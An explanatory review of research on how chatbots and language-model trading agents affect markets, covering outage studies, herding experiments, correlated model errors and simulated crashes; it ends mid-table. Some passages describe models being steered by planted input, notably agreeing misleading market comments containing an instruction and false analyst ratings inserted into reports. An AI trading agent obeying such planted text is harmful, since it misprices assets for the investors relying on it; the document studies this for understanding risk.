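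Chatbots may also divide investors, as the earlier evidence on disagreement among language models suggests. Cheng, Hu and Li found that such disagreement slowed the immediate price response to large companies' profit announcements and lengthened the later price drift for small companies. This is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that mainly gives everyone the same view, although different groups of users could share different errors.

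Account records would best distinguish between the explanations. A researcher could compare the trades of people who used a chatbot with those of similar people who didn't, check whether the users bought and sold the same shares at the same time, and then follow prices for several weeks. The test would also need many outages. Wu counted 175 failures of OpenAI's developer services that lasted between an hour and a day, so outages are no longer scarce.

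### Effects that last longer than an outage

Outages show quick reactions but can miss the effects of long-term use, as Wu's study of cryptocurrency markets illustrates. The study followed the operators of programs that trade on the Ethereum blockchain, which publicly records each new program's release and every trade it makes.

During an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was also low two days later, presumably because the outage had delayed programs that developers would have finished by then. Trading by programs already in use hardly changed. If many of those programs contained the same AI-written mistake, they would keep acting on it together during an outage, so a study of outages would miss that kind of correlated trading.

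In spring 2023, Italy's data-protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks, a longer interruption than the outages. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that spreads on Italian shares widened during the ban, whereas both outage studies found that spreads narrowed when ChatGPT failed. Spreads widened most for companies with few institutional investors and little analyst coverage. Analysts based in Italy also published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

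These results could differ because the interruptions lasted different lengths of time. Over a few hours, the main change may be that dealers face fewer customers who have an advantage over them. Over several weeks, analysts produce less research, everyone knows less about smaller companies, and trading in them becomes riskier for dealers. The Italian market contains many more thinly followed companies than He's sample of shares popular with US investors, so the type of company might explain the difference instead.

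The ban also affected what people owned. He summarises a study by Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov, who found that during the ban investors' holdings moved together more and their portfolios became more volatile, while their risk-adjusted returns did not change. Losing the chatbot apparently made people less diversified, which agrees with Baldinger's finding that Mezzi's users diversified more after adopting one.

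Comparing the market before and after ChatGPT's release covers the longest period but is the weakest way to rule out other explanations. CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* summarises a study by Jenny Stanco and Kee Chung of US shares from November 2021 to November 2023. After the release, shares of companies with a lot of public information traded more, were less volatile and easier to trade, and were priced more efficiently. These measures changed much less or not at all for companies with little public information.

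He's results would predict the opposite, since they imply that ChatGPT makes shares more volatile and more expensive to trade. However, share prices fell for much of 2022 as interest rates rose, and 2023 was calmer. Comparing against low-information companies removes some of that difference, but companies with extensive public information are usually large, and large companies may have recovered differently. He also cites a study by Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou that found individual investors' trades agreed more closely with AI-generated sentiment after ChatGPT's release. That is consistent with correlated trading, but also with people and models getting better at reading the same news.

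### More users, smaller gains?

The effect could reverse as chatbots spread. Lee reports that Cheng attributes the gains in efficiency to a relatively small number of people trading with ChatGPT. Cheng warns that if nearly everyone relied on one tool, there would "only be one voice in the market", and poor information could move all prices in the wrong direction.

Jiawei Wang models this idea in *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*. In the model, adopting LLMs makes investors' orders more informative but their errors more correlated, so market efficiency first rises with adoption and then falls.

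A simple invented case shows how such a hump can arise. Suppose investors without chatbots all make the same error about a share, with a variance of 1. Chatbot users avoid that error but share a smaller, unrelated one, with a variance of 0.5. If a fraction a of the money follows chatbots, the variance of the average error is

(1 − a)² + 0.5a².

It is 1 when nobody uses a chatbot and falls to about 0.33 when two-thirds of the money follows one, because the two shared errors partly cancel. It rises to 0.5 when everyone uses one. In this example, universal use is still better than no use, but the best result needs some investors who don't follow the chatbot.

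Wang tested the idea with variance ratios, which measure whether price moves tend to continue. The ratio is the variance of a two-period return divided by twice the variance of a one-period return. It is 1 if the correlation between one return and the next is zero, 1.1 if the correlation is 0.1 because prices absorb news gradually, and 0.9 if the correlation is −0.1 because prices overshoot and come back. Wang found that variance ratios rose during ChatGPT outages and concluded that prices were absorbing information more slowly. That conclusion holds only if the ratio was near or above 1 before the outages. A rise from 0.9 to 1 would mean less overshooting, which would support He's conclusion.

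Wang also found that companies more exposed to ChatGPT, judged by how outages affected them, gained more in efficiency after its launch. The gains peaked after about 10.5 months, around mid-October 2023. Timing doesn't easily explain why the studies disagree. The outages Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied all came before the peak, which fits their favourable result, but so did 14 of He's 21 outages and about three-quarters of He's outage minutes. Finding out whether timing matters would require separate estimates for He's early and late outages. The peak could also reflect other changes in late 2023, because adoption changed over the same period.

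*Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, by LeCompte, describes a test by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that uses outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. The test distinguishes severe failures of one provider from failures of several at once, and focuses on companies that had news during an outage that lasted beyond the market's close. If chatbots help investors absorb news, the stock of a company with good news during such an outage should rise less than usual at first and keep rising in the following days. If chatbots cause overreaction, the first rise during an outage should be closer to the lasting one. In either case, a failure of several providers should have a larger effect because fewer users can switch to another chatbot.

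Prices might also become more informative in one sense and less so in another. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, compares an investor who visits a supplier and discovers strong orders with one whose AI finds a pattern in published reports. Both can trade profitably, but only the first investor adds a fact that was not already public. If she also starts using AI, she learns more from the published reports, so her private clue changes her forecast less and she trades on it less. In Shimao's formula, if her uncertainty about the company's prospects, the error in her clue and the unpredictable part of the payoff all have the same variance, an AI that halves the first variance cuts her trading on the clue by a quarter.

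In a numerical version of the model, as advanced AI spread, prices lost about 13% of the information they held beyond what the best public analysis could find. But they became about 36% more informative for people with limited tools, because they now reflected analysis those people could not do themselves. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but some outside evidence points the same way. Shimao gave two language models the same financial data and an invented private estimate of a company's next profit surprise. The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than GPT-5.2 did.

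Prices could therefore become more informative in the long run, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao found, while individual investors' own observations influence them less. Measuring that loss of influence would require separating facts that companies had already published from facts that only some investors knew, and neither outage study does this.

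## Laboratory tests of whether language models herd

The two outage studies had no data on what each investor knew before trading, so they could not directly test whether ChatGPT's users ignored their own information. In a laboratory, the researcher gives participants private information and can check who uses it. Two economists ran such a test on finance professionals in the 2000s, and in 2025 two others replaced the professionals with language models.

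### A market where the price reacts

Share prices change as investors buy and sell, unlike the prices in Banerjee's restaurant example. In *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed that these price changes prevent herding if investors are unsure only whether a piece of news is good or bad. Herding can occur if they are also unsure whether there is any news.

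In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2009) turned this theory into a game, which 32 people who worked at financial institutions in London played in groups of eight. According to Investment Executive, 47% were market analysts and 28% were traders.

The game has one asset, which starts at a price of 50. News makes it worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability, but nobody learns which until the end. A trader may receive a private signal, white for good or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders act one at a time, and each can buy one unit, sell one unit or abstain. Everyone sees the earlier trades. A computer acts as market maker and sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value given those trades. Someone who buys at 60 gains 40 if the asset turns out to be worth 100 and loses 60 if it is worth 0.

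Cipriani and Guarino asked participants what they would do with a white signal and what they would do with a blue one. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal. Records of real trades can't be used to detect this because they don't include what the trader would have done with a different signal.

### When following the crowd pays

In one version of the game, the certain-event market, everyone knows that there is news and every trader has a signal. If the first trader buys, she must have had a good signal, so the price rises to 70. A second trader with a bad signal reasons that the two signals cancel, values the asset at 50, and sells. After two purchases the price is 84.5, and a trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70, so she sells too. Because the price already includes everything a trader can learn from earlier trades, she has only her own signal to act on, and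 herding is never profitable.

In the uncertain-event market, there is a 15% chance of news. Without news, the asset stays at 50 and every trader buys, sells or abstains at random. With news, 95% of traders have a signal and the rest trade at random. A trader with a signal knows that there is news, so she treats each earlier trade as 95% likely to come from someone informed. The market maker doesn't know whether there is news, so it puts that probability at 0.15 × 0.95, or about 14%.

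The trader and the market maker therefore learn different amounts from the same purchase. For the trader, the chance that the previous person would buy is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05/3 = 68% if the asset is worth 100, and 30% if it is worth 0. Each purchase therefore multiplies her odds on 100 by about 2.26. The same calculation with 14% in place of 95% multiplies the market maker's odds by only 1.17. A bad signal of her own multiplies the trader's odds by 3/7.

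| Earlier trades | Price | Value to a trader with a bad signal | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | Sell |
| One purchase | 54.0 | 49.2 | Sell |
| Two purchases | 57.9 | 68.6 | Buy |

After two purchases, a trader expects to gain about 10.7 by buying and to lose as much by selling, so if she is rational she ignores her own signal. These prices assume the 14% stays fixed. A market maker who grew more suspicious with each purchase would charge 60.3 after two, still well below 68.6.

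The crowd can be wrong. If the asset is worthless, there is about a 9% chance that the first two traders will both buy, and the informed traders who come next will also buy, whatever their signals. The herding ends once the price has risen far enough to make private signals matter again. Avery and Zemsky found that herding need not distort prices much in this setting, but that it can cause serious short-run mispricing if it is also uncertain how good the traders' information is.

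Cipriani and Guarino found that the professionals behaved roughly as the theory predicts. The professionals seldom herded in the certain-event market, though some traded against both the crowd and their own signal. They herded more in the uncertain-event market, but less than predicted. In both markets they sometimes abstained when, in theory, they should have traded, which kept their information out of the price.

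### Four language models play the game

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the game with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played the part of all 32 traders. Each trader received the rules, the price, the earlier trades and a record of its own past decisions and reasons. The asset values, signals and order of trading were the same for all four models, so these can't explain differences between the models.

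| Decision | Professionals, certain event | Models, certain event | Professionals, uncertain event | Models, uncertain event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, abstain on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade whatever the signal (a trading cascade) | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| of which herding | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
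| Abstain whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Buy on a bad signal, sell on a good one | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. In their summary, the models acted on their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models fell into cascades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and all the models' cascades went against the crowd.

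The gap in herding itself is smaller than those figures suggest. The professionals herded in only about 5% or 6% of decisions, and their other cascades either went against the crowd or came when purchases and sales were equal. Hansen and Lee had to estimate that split by simulation because the original study did not report it in enough detail. Each model faced only 32 market situations in each version of the game (four sessions of eight trades), with eight copies of the model answering in each. Testing thousands of different situations would give better evidence.

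### A shortcut that looks like independence

The models' explanations suggest why they didn't herd. In one session, traders had bought four times, sold once and abstained once, and the price stood at 61.77. Claude 3.7 received a bad signal and valued the asset at 30, reasoning that there was a 30% chance it was worth 100, so it chose to sell. The correct value was 83, so it should have bought. It had used the signal's accuracy but ignored the earlier trades. Nearly two-thirds of all the explanations contained the same error. Hansen and Lee caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but here they fit the decisions closely.

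Someone using the shortcut always values the asset at 70 after a good signal and at 30 after a bad one. In the uncertain-event market, the price stays between those values unless the numbers of purchases and sales differ by six, which rarely happens in eight trades. The shortcut therefore almost always leads to buying on a good signal and selling on a bad one, which would explain the score of 97%.

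In the certain-event market, a single purchase raises the price to exactly 70. The shortcut then gives no reason to trade on a good signal, so a model using it abstains. Two purchases raise the price to 84.5, above both values, and a model using the shortcut sells whatever its signal. This mistake accounts for most of the models' abstentions and for the cascades against the crowd. Llama 3, the exception, seldom used the shortcut and followed its signals in 98% of decisions in this market, compared with 37% for Claude 3.5.

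Hansen and Lee call following one's signal "rational", but it is not always the most profitable choice. In the uncertain-event market, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never herded.

### Telling the models when herding pays

Hansen and Lee told the models that one unit of the game's currency was worth a million pounds, or that they were professional traders who maximised their firm's profits, and the results hardly changed. The four models in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) also herded weakly by default, but suitable profiles raised their herding to human levels or beyond. A trading firm that wrote its own instructions could therefore get either weak or strong herding.

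Hansen and Lee then changed the instructions to state when herding was the best choice. In the uncertain-event market, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0. Herding also became the best choice more often, in 82% of decisions, probably because each trade that followed the crowd made the crowd look larger to the next trader.

This experiment supplied an answer that no real trader has, since nobody in a share market knows the chance that the previous buyer was informed. Hansen and Lee treat the experiment as a stand-in for a firm that tunes a model to make money. A more capable model might also work out the answer unaided. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a large set of experiments on several families of models, found that advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about forming beliefs, and this game is such a task.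 A model that did the full calculation would never herd in the certain-event market but would often herd in the uncertain-event one. Better reasoning could therefore produce more herding than Hansen and Lee observed, though that herding would be profitable.

Hansen and Lee simulated markets of 100 trades to see how this would affect prices, with traders making each kind of decision as often as in the experiments. Prices reached the true value faster with AI traders than with human ones. With models that could identify when to herd, the typical market was even more accurate, but a few ended far from the true value. At least three-quarters of these models' markets ended within 0.13 of the true value, but in the worst, misleading signals started a cascade that left the price off by 99.99 out of a possible 100.

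The simulation probably makes the ordinary models look better than they are, because it holds their mix of decisions fixed as the price moves. Models that used the shortcut would start selling regardless of their signal once the price passed 70, which would stop the price from reaching 100. Hansen and Lee reran the experiment with 20 trades and found similar decisions, but the simulated market had 100 trades.

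### When red means good news

Hansen and Lee repeated the game, replacing white and blue, which have no obvious financial meaning, with green for a good signal and red for a bad one. The models followed their signals 98.5% of the time in the uncertain-event market. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, so that red meant good news, the models followed their signals correctly only 51% of the time. A program that simply applied the rules would have made the same decisions in both versions.

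Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, selling on good signals and buying on bad ones. Llama 3 often bought on either colour, and in some explanations it treated green as encouraging even while stating that green was the bad signal. It also sometimes herded. Nova Pro mostly made the right decisions, and Claude 3.7, the newest and strongest of the four, was unaffected.

Real markets can mislead models in a similar way. Higher unemployment is bad news, but share prices sometimes rise in response because investors expect lower interest rates. A model that has learned that bad news usually lowers prices could misread such an event, and every copy of it would make the same mistake. Claude 3.7's result suggests that better models are less prone to this, though one model's result on one test is weak evidence.

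### Newer models and the music shop

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Hansen and Lee were still presenting results from them in June 2026. The closest test of newer models uses songs instead of shares. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the music-shop experiment in which people could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. They ran it with 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

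In an experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, copies of one model took turns recommending songs. Each saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, it also saw how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers measured how much seeing these counts shifted a population's recommendations from those the same model made without them. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as in the original human experiment when the titles were in random order, and four times as large when the most recommended songs came first.

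More capable models herded less. Models that reason before answering strayed less than half as far as the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. But even these models did not reliably correct a bad start. In the human experiment, later choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 trials. The models' choices showed almost no such shift on average when popular songs came first.

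Hashemi and colleagues warn that the comparison with people is loose, because people heard the songs and the models only read the lyrics. The song experiment also has no price to discourage latecomers, but that cannot fully explain why its results differ from those of the trading game. Hansen and Lee also ran a version of the game in which the price stayed at 50, and their models still followed their signals more than 99% of the time, although herding would have been profitable in about a third of decisions.

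A more likely explanation is the quality of the private information. The trading game gave each model an exact probability to calculate a value from. The song experiment gave the models lyrics and an invented listener's taste in music, which don't settle which song is better, so the counts were the clearest information available. Investors' evidence is usually more like the lyrics than like a signal that is right exactly 70% of the time.

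### Copying the analyst

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 reports in which professional analysts rate a company's shares bullish, neutral or bearish in the opening sentence and then explain why. They asked language models for their own rating after showing them the report as written, without its opening sentence, or with a false rating in that sentence.

| Model | Agreed with the analyst, rating removed | Agreed with the analyst, rating shown | Gave the false rating when shown one |
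|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

The rise in agreement when the models saw the real rating is weak evidence of herding, because a sensible reader would give an analyst's opinion some weight. The false ratings are a better test. Without a rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only about one report in eight, so its own judgement would rarely have matched a false rating. When shown a false rating, it repeated it in a third of cases, so the planted sentence must have caused most of those answers. Still, 16 of the 19 models tested rejected the false rating more often than they accepted it, so the rest of the report usually had more influence.

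Hu and Zhao also checked the ratings against how the shares later performed and found that analysts and models were both right about 33% of the time, which is what guessing at random among three answers would achieve. Removing every strongly opinionated sentence from the reports raised most models' scores, but the best reached only 37.7%. Hu and Zhao classified 40% of the outcomes as neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten every model. The accuracy scores therefore can't show whether independent models make better investors.

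Copying analysts' ratings matters more for sentiment, because the analysts rated 72% of the shares bullish and only 0.3% bearish. A model that adopts their ratings passes this optimism on to users who may never have read an analyst's report. If many models are given the same report, they will also pass on the same rating.

In the trading game, models saw the earlier trades as a bare list and had to work out what others knew. The analyst reports stated someone else's conclusion at the top. The two results are compatible if models give most weight to the most plainly stated information, which was the private signal in the game and the analyst's opinion in the reports.

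### Human biases in 48 models

A question's wording can also affect a model's recommendation. Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans tested 48 models for 11 biases that psychologists have found in human investors. LeCompte, in *AIs Only Human?*, reports that the researchers used 25 pairs of questions for each bias, for 13,200 comparisons in all. The two questions in a pair contained the same relevant facts, but one was worded in a way that could elicit the bias.

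*Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes pairs of questions put to the models. In one pair, the first question described a bond with a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating, a mark of low risk, and the second described a bond with a 10% chance of losing it. The models were much more likely to recommend the first bond. In another pair, both questions supplied everything needed to value a share, but one also gave the share's price a year earlier, $50. Adding that price changed the answer, although it should not have mattered.

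Newer models were less sensitive to wording and to irrelevant prices but more averse to losses. *Behavioral Economics of AI* similarly found that as models advance, their answers become more human-like on tasks about preferences, such as how much risk to accept, rather than beliefs. If loss aversion makes a model more cautious with all its users after a price drop, they may reduce their holdings at about the same time, even without copying one another.

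### Independent of the crowd, but not of one another

The trading game gives each trader a separate signal, so the traders' errors largely cancel, but people who ask the same model about the same company do not have separate signals.

Suppose 1,000 investors are deciding whether to buy or sell an overpriced share. If each has an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, about 700 sell and 300 buy, and the price falls as it should. If instead all 1,000 rely on one model's reading of the company's accounts, which is also right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that they all buy. The order imbalance would then be 100% in the wrong direction, although this is correlated trading rather than herding.

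A wrong model can lead most investors to buy even if only a minority follow it. If a fraction f follow the model and 30% of the rest buy based on their own independent signals, the proportion who buy is f + 0.3(1 − f), which exceeds half once f is above about 29%.

Hansen and Lee's experiment contains small examples of traders making the same mistake without copying one another, because they all ran on the same model. In one round the price was 30, and every Claude 3.5 trader abstained on a bad signal because the shortcut valued the asset at exactly 30. When the colours changed, every decision by that model was wrong. Hansen and Lee treated this problem as separate from herding and left it to other research.

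How much such mistakes overlap in practice also depends on how similar companies' models are. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that applied Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny's herding measure to live trading by such agents.

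## Simulated markets with many AI traders

Hansen and Lee tested one decision at a time. In a real market, the orders of thousands of AI traders would change the price they all see next. Trading records rarely show which orders came from AI, so researchers study this feedback in simulated markets of AI traders.

### How a simulated market works

The researcher first decides what the asset is worth, say $100 a share, and can change that value partway through. Traders then place orders in rounds. Some are noise traders, which buy and sell at random. Others are AI traders, which see the price, their own cash and shares, and whatever news or estimates of value the researcher supplies. After each round, a rule turns the orders into a new price, such as

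new price = old price + d × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders.

The number d determines how much net buying moves the price. Suppose 100 traders trade one share each, with 70 buying and 30 selling. Net buying is 40 shares, or 0.4 per trader. If d is 5, as it might be for a small company's shares, the price rises by $2. If d is 1, it rises by 40 cents.

Because the researcher knows the fundamental value, mispricing is the gap between the price and that value. Nobody can measure this gap for most real shares. But the researcher also chooses d, the mix of traders, and what they see, and each choice affects the result.

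### How alike the models' errors are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly language models trade before putting them in a simulated market. They gave seven models 64 invented scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

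The researchers then separated each model's trades into a part that responded to mispricing and a remainder. Suppose a model usually buys one share for every dollar by which the price is below value. If it buys 26 shares when the gap is $20, the remainder is 6 shares. They compared these remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

The remainders were more alike when the two models were more capable, whether the researchers measured capability by users' votes in Chatbot Arena or by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Two models from the same developer were not detectably more alike than two from different developers.

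The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between their remainders. By the variance formula given earlier, averaging seven models would give a variance of about 0.012, compared with 0.003 if their remainders were uncorrelated.

The link with capability is plausible but rests on only seven models. Each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, which would lower their measured correlation even if their reasoning were just as similar. Some of the remainder can come from sensible trades rather than errors, as when two models both give weight to a well-founded analyst's view.

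Tests outside trading have found even higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so consulting all three is equivalent to consulting about 1.2 independent forecasters. The researchers compare that correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the human range comes from earlier research on crowds. Some correlation would exist even among forecasters who had nothing in common, because an event that nobody expects makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

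*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by asking models for rough estimates of quantities, which have fixed answers. Across 15 small models, errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme answers. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around its usual answer. Combining ten answers from the same model therefore removes most of the random variation, but the error in its usual answer remains, and other models tend to share it. Models from the same family were again no more alike than others.

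Copies of one model add little independent information to a market. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies in a simulated prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, a difference that could be due to chance.

There is also evidence outside trading that better models make more similar errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on language models' trading signals, cites a comparison of more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

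### Sound and misleading information

Traders can price a share well even when their trades are correlated. Ross and colleagues tested this in a market with one share, whose value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 two-thirds of the way through. Noise traders traded alongside copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). The AI traders received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the share's value.

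With all three models, the average gap between price and value shrank steadily as AI traders replaced noise traders. This is unsurprising, since the AI traders had a good estimate of value and the noise traders had none. When every trader was an AI, the average gap was about $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini had the smallest gap because it placed the largest orders for a given mispricing, although it had the lowest capability scores of the three.

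Ross and colleagues then also showed every AI trader eight market comments in every round. In one version, the comments were ordinary and pointed in different directions, and the AI traders still priced the share better than noise traders alone. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure.

A trader who believed those comments when the share was worth $120 would value it at roughly $92 to $96, and so would sell at $105 even though the share was $15 too cheap. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Without the misleading comments, every order the AI traders placed moved the price towards value. With them, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, which is below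 the 50% expected from choosing at random between buying and selling.

This is an extreme test because the comments all agreed, never stopped and included an instruction. By contrast, market rumours like the false report of a tariff pause in April 2025 lasted minutes before someone denied them. The simulated market also had no informed traders who might have read something else and bought. A milder test would probably produce smaller errors, but nobody knows how much smaller.

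The experiments also don't connect capability to market harm as directly as the paper's title suggests. Each simulated market contained copies of a single model, so similarity between capable models from different developers could not have affected the results. No experiment gave each trader different misleading comments. Comparing that setup with one where all traders saw the same comments would show how much of the damage came from traders being wrong and how much from their being wrong in the same way.

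### Two independent investors

Kohli simulates a larger market, in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. The market contains 20 large US companies, whose returns without AI come from 8,312 days of real data between 1990 and 2022. The agents follow equations and are not language models. Kohli took the similarity of the agents' views from Ross and colleagues' estimate, so the two studies are not independent evidence of how similar AI agents' views are.

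The result that the clients' views are worth about 2.0 independent investors comes from three numbers:

- Different models share about 48% of the variation in their views.
- Two randomly chosen users have a 66% chance of using the same provider's chatbot, because one provider had about 80% of worldwide use in September 2026.
- Each client's own circumstances account for 40% of the variation in the advice.

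The shared fraction of the advice that comes from the model is therefore 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66 = 0.82. Multiplying this by the 60% that does not depend on the client gives a correlation of 0.49, and 1/0.49 is about 2.0.

The figure depends most on how much of the variation comes from personal circumstances. If that share were 80% instead of 40%, the figure would be about 6. If every client used a different provider's model, it would rise only to about 3.5, because the models would still share 48% of their views. The 40% is an assumption, and the studies of real conversations described earlier found that answers vary a good deal between users.

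### Why the whole market falls

As described earlier, such similar views mostly caused crowding in Kohli's simulations, while market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut clients' risk.

Half of the agents had a volatility target. If a client's target was 12% and the portfolio's measured volatility rose to 16%, the agent cut the client's shares to 12/16, or 75%, of their usual amount. Nearly a third had a loss rule, which halved a client's shares once the portfolio had fallen more than 15% from its peak. Agents that measure the same market in the same way reach these limits at about the same time.

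Kohli measured the severity of the selling by the five-day falls that AI agents caused, using the size of fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. This was 0.62% when AI managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These falls were about one and a half to two times as large as with an older type of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. Replacing many independent providers with a single one did not make the falls larger.

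Ordinary volatility hardly changed, even when AI managed 15% of the market. The added risk appeared in rare, fast falls, so a regulator who watched only average volatility would miss it.

Concentration mattered more when one provider's model went wrong than when all providers received the same false news. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. The shared false news caused a fall of about 1.2% at both levels of concentration, as one would expect from Ross and colleagues' experiment with misleading comments.

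### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also added the agents to the actual returns of seven periods of market stress.

| Period | Fall without AI agents | Change in the fall when AI manages 10% of the market | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | ±0.6 |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | 1.1 points deeper | ±0.8 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | ±0.3 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | ±0.4 |
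| 2018 | 23.2% | 0.9 points deeper | ±1.5 |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | ±1.1 |
| 2022 | 17.8% | 0.2 points shallower | ±1.0 |

The 2020 effect of 858 basis points would have turned a fall of about 40% into one of about 48%. It is more than three times the next largest effect, so it is a poor guide to a typical crisis. In 2020 prices fell so fast that the agents' selling added to everyone else's. In the slow declines of 2008 and 2022, the agents sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

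Investors with similar rules were already selling in the real crash of 2020, and Kohli's agents add to that selling without replacing anyone. The model also has no professional investors who see the agents selling and buy from them. Such investors would make the fall smaller, unless they expected more selling and sold first. Kohli acknowledges both possibilities and notes that large-scale data on AI advisers' trades do not yet exist.

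### Remedies in the simulation

Kohli compared several remedies by how much they changed the severe five-day falls when AI managed 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in severe AI-caused falls |
|---|---|
| Spread clients evenly over ten model providers | No detectable change |
| Double the influence of personal circumstances on the advice | 6% larger |
| Add a large amount of random noise to each agent's views | 12% larger |
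| Spread each agent's trades over five days | 24% smaller |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules between clients | 52% smaller |
| Limit AI trading on days when total AI orders are heavy | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Combine slower trades, varied settings and the limit | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. Random noise was the worst remedy, because agents that kept changing their decisions traded far more and had risk-adjusted losses of up to 2.26% a year.

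Slower trading and varied settings work best with different rules. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced severe falls by 65%, while slower trading reduced them by 19%. When every agent had a loss rule, slower trading reduced severe falls by 34%, while varying the settings made no detectable difference. Even without varied settings, clients reach the 15% loss limit at different times because some hold more shares than others.

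Personal advice made market-wide falls slightly worse but reduced crowding in individual shares by about 15% among agents with strong views. The right remedy therefore depends on whether the concern is a market-wide crash or overpricing of a few companies' shares.

### What price impact does to the results

Kohli's main simulations use the square-root law of price impact described earlier, and selling did not feed on itself without limit at any level of AI use. When he instead assumed that impact is proportional to order size, and gave every client the risk rules, severe falls grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the AI share rose from 5% to 20%. Under the square-root law, quadrupling the AI share would roughly double the falls.

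The conclusion about model providers is less sensitive, since provider concentration did not increase severe falls under either assumption. The remedies were also robust, with the combined remedy reducing severe falls by 59% to 70% across 14 alternative assumptions. These checks all keep Kohli's basic design, in which agents with different providers follow the same kinds of risk rules. If each provider's model determined when its agents sold, using several providers could help more.

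### How many agents turn a sell-off into a crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 108 invented market situations each, three times, and asked whether to buy, sell or hold a position of 300 shares. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought shares that had just fallen, but sometimes sold when its position was already losing money.

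Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, in which up to 800 agents sold or bought as often as the models had. The market also contained value traders, who buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. An outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowered the price by 2.6% when there were no agents. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash.

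| Agents following DeepSeek's decisions | Runs in which the sell-off became a crash |
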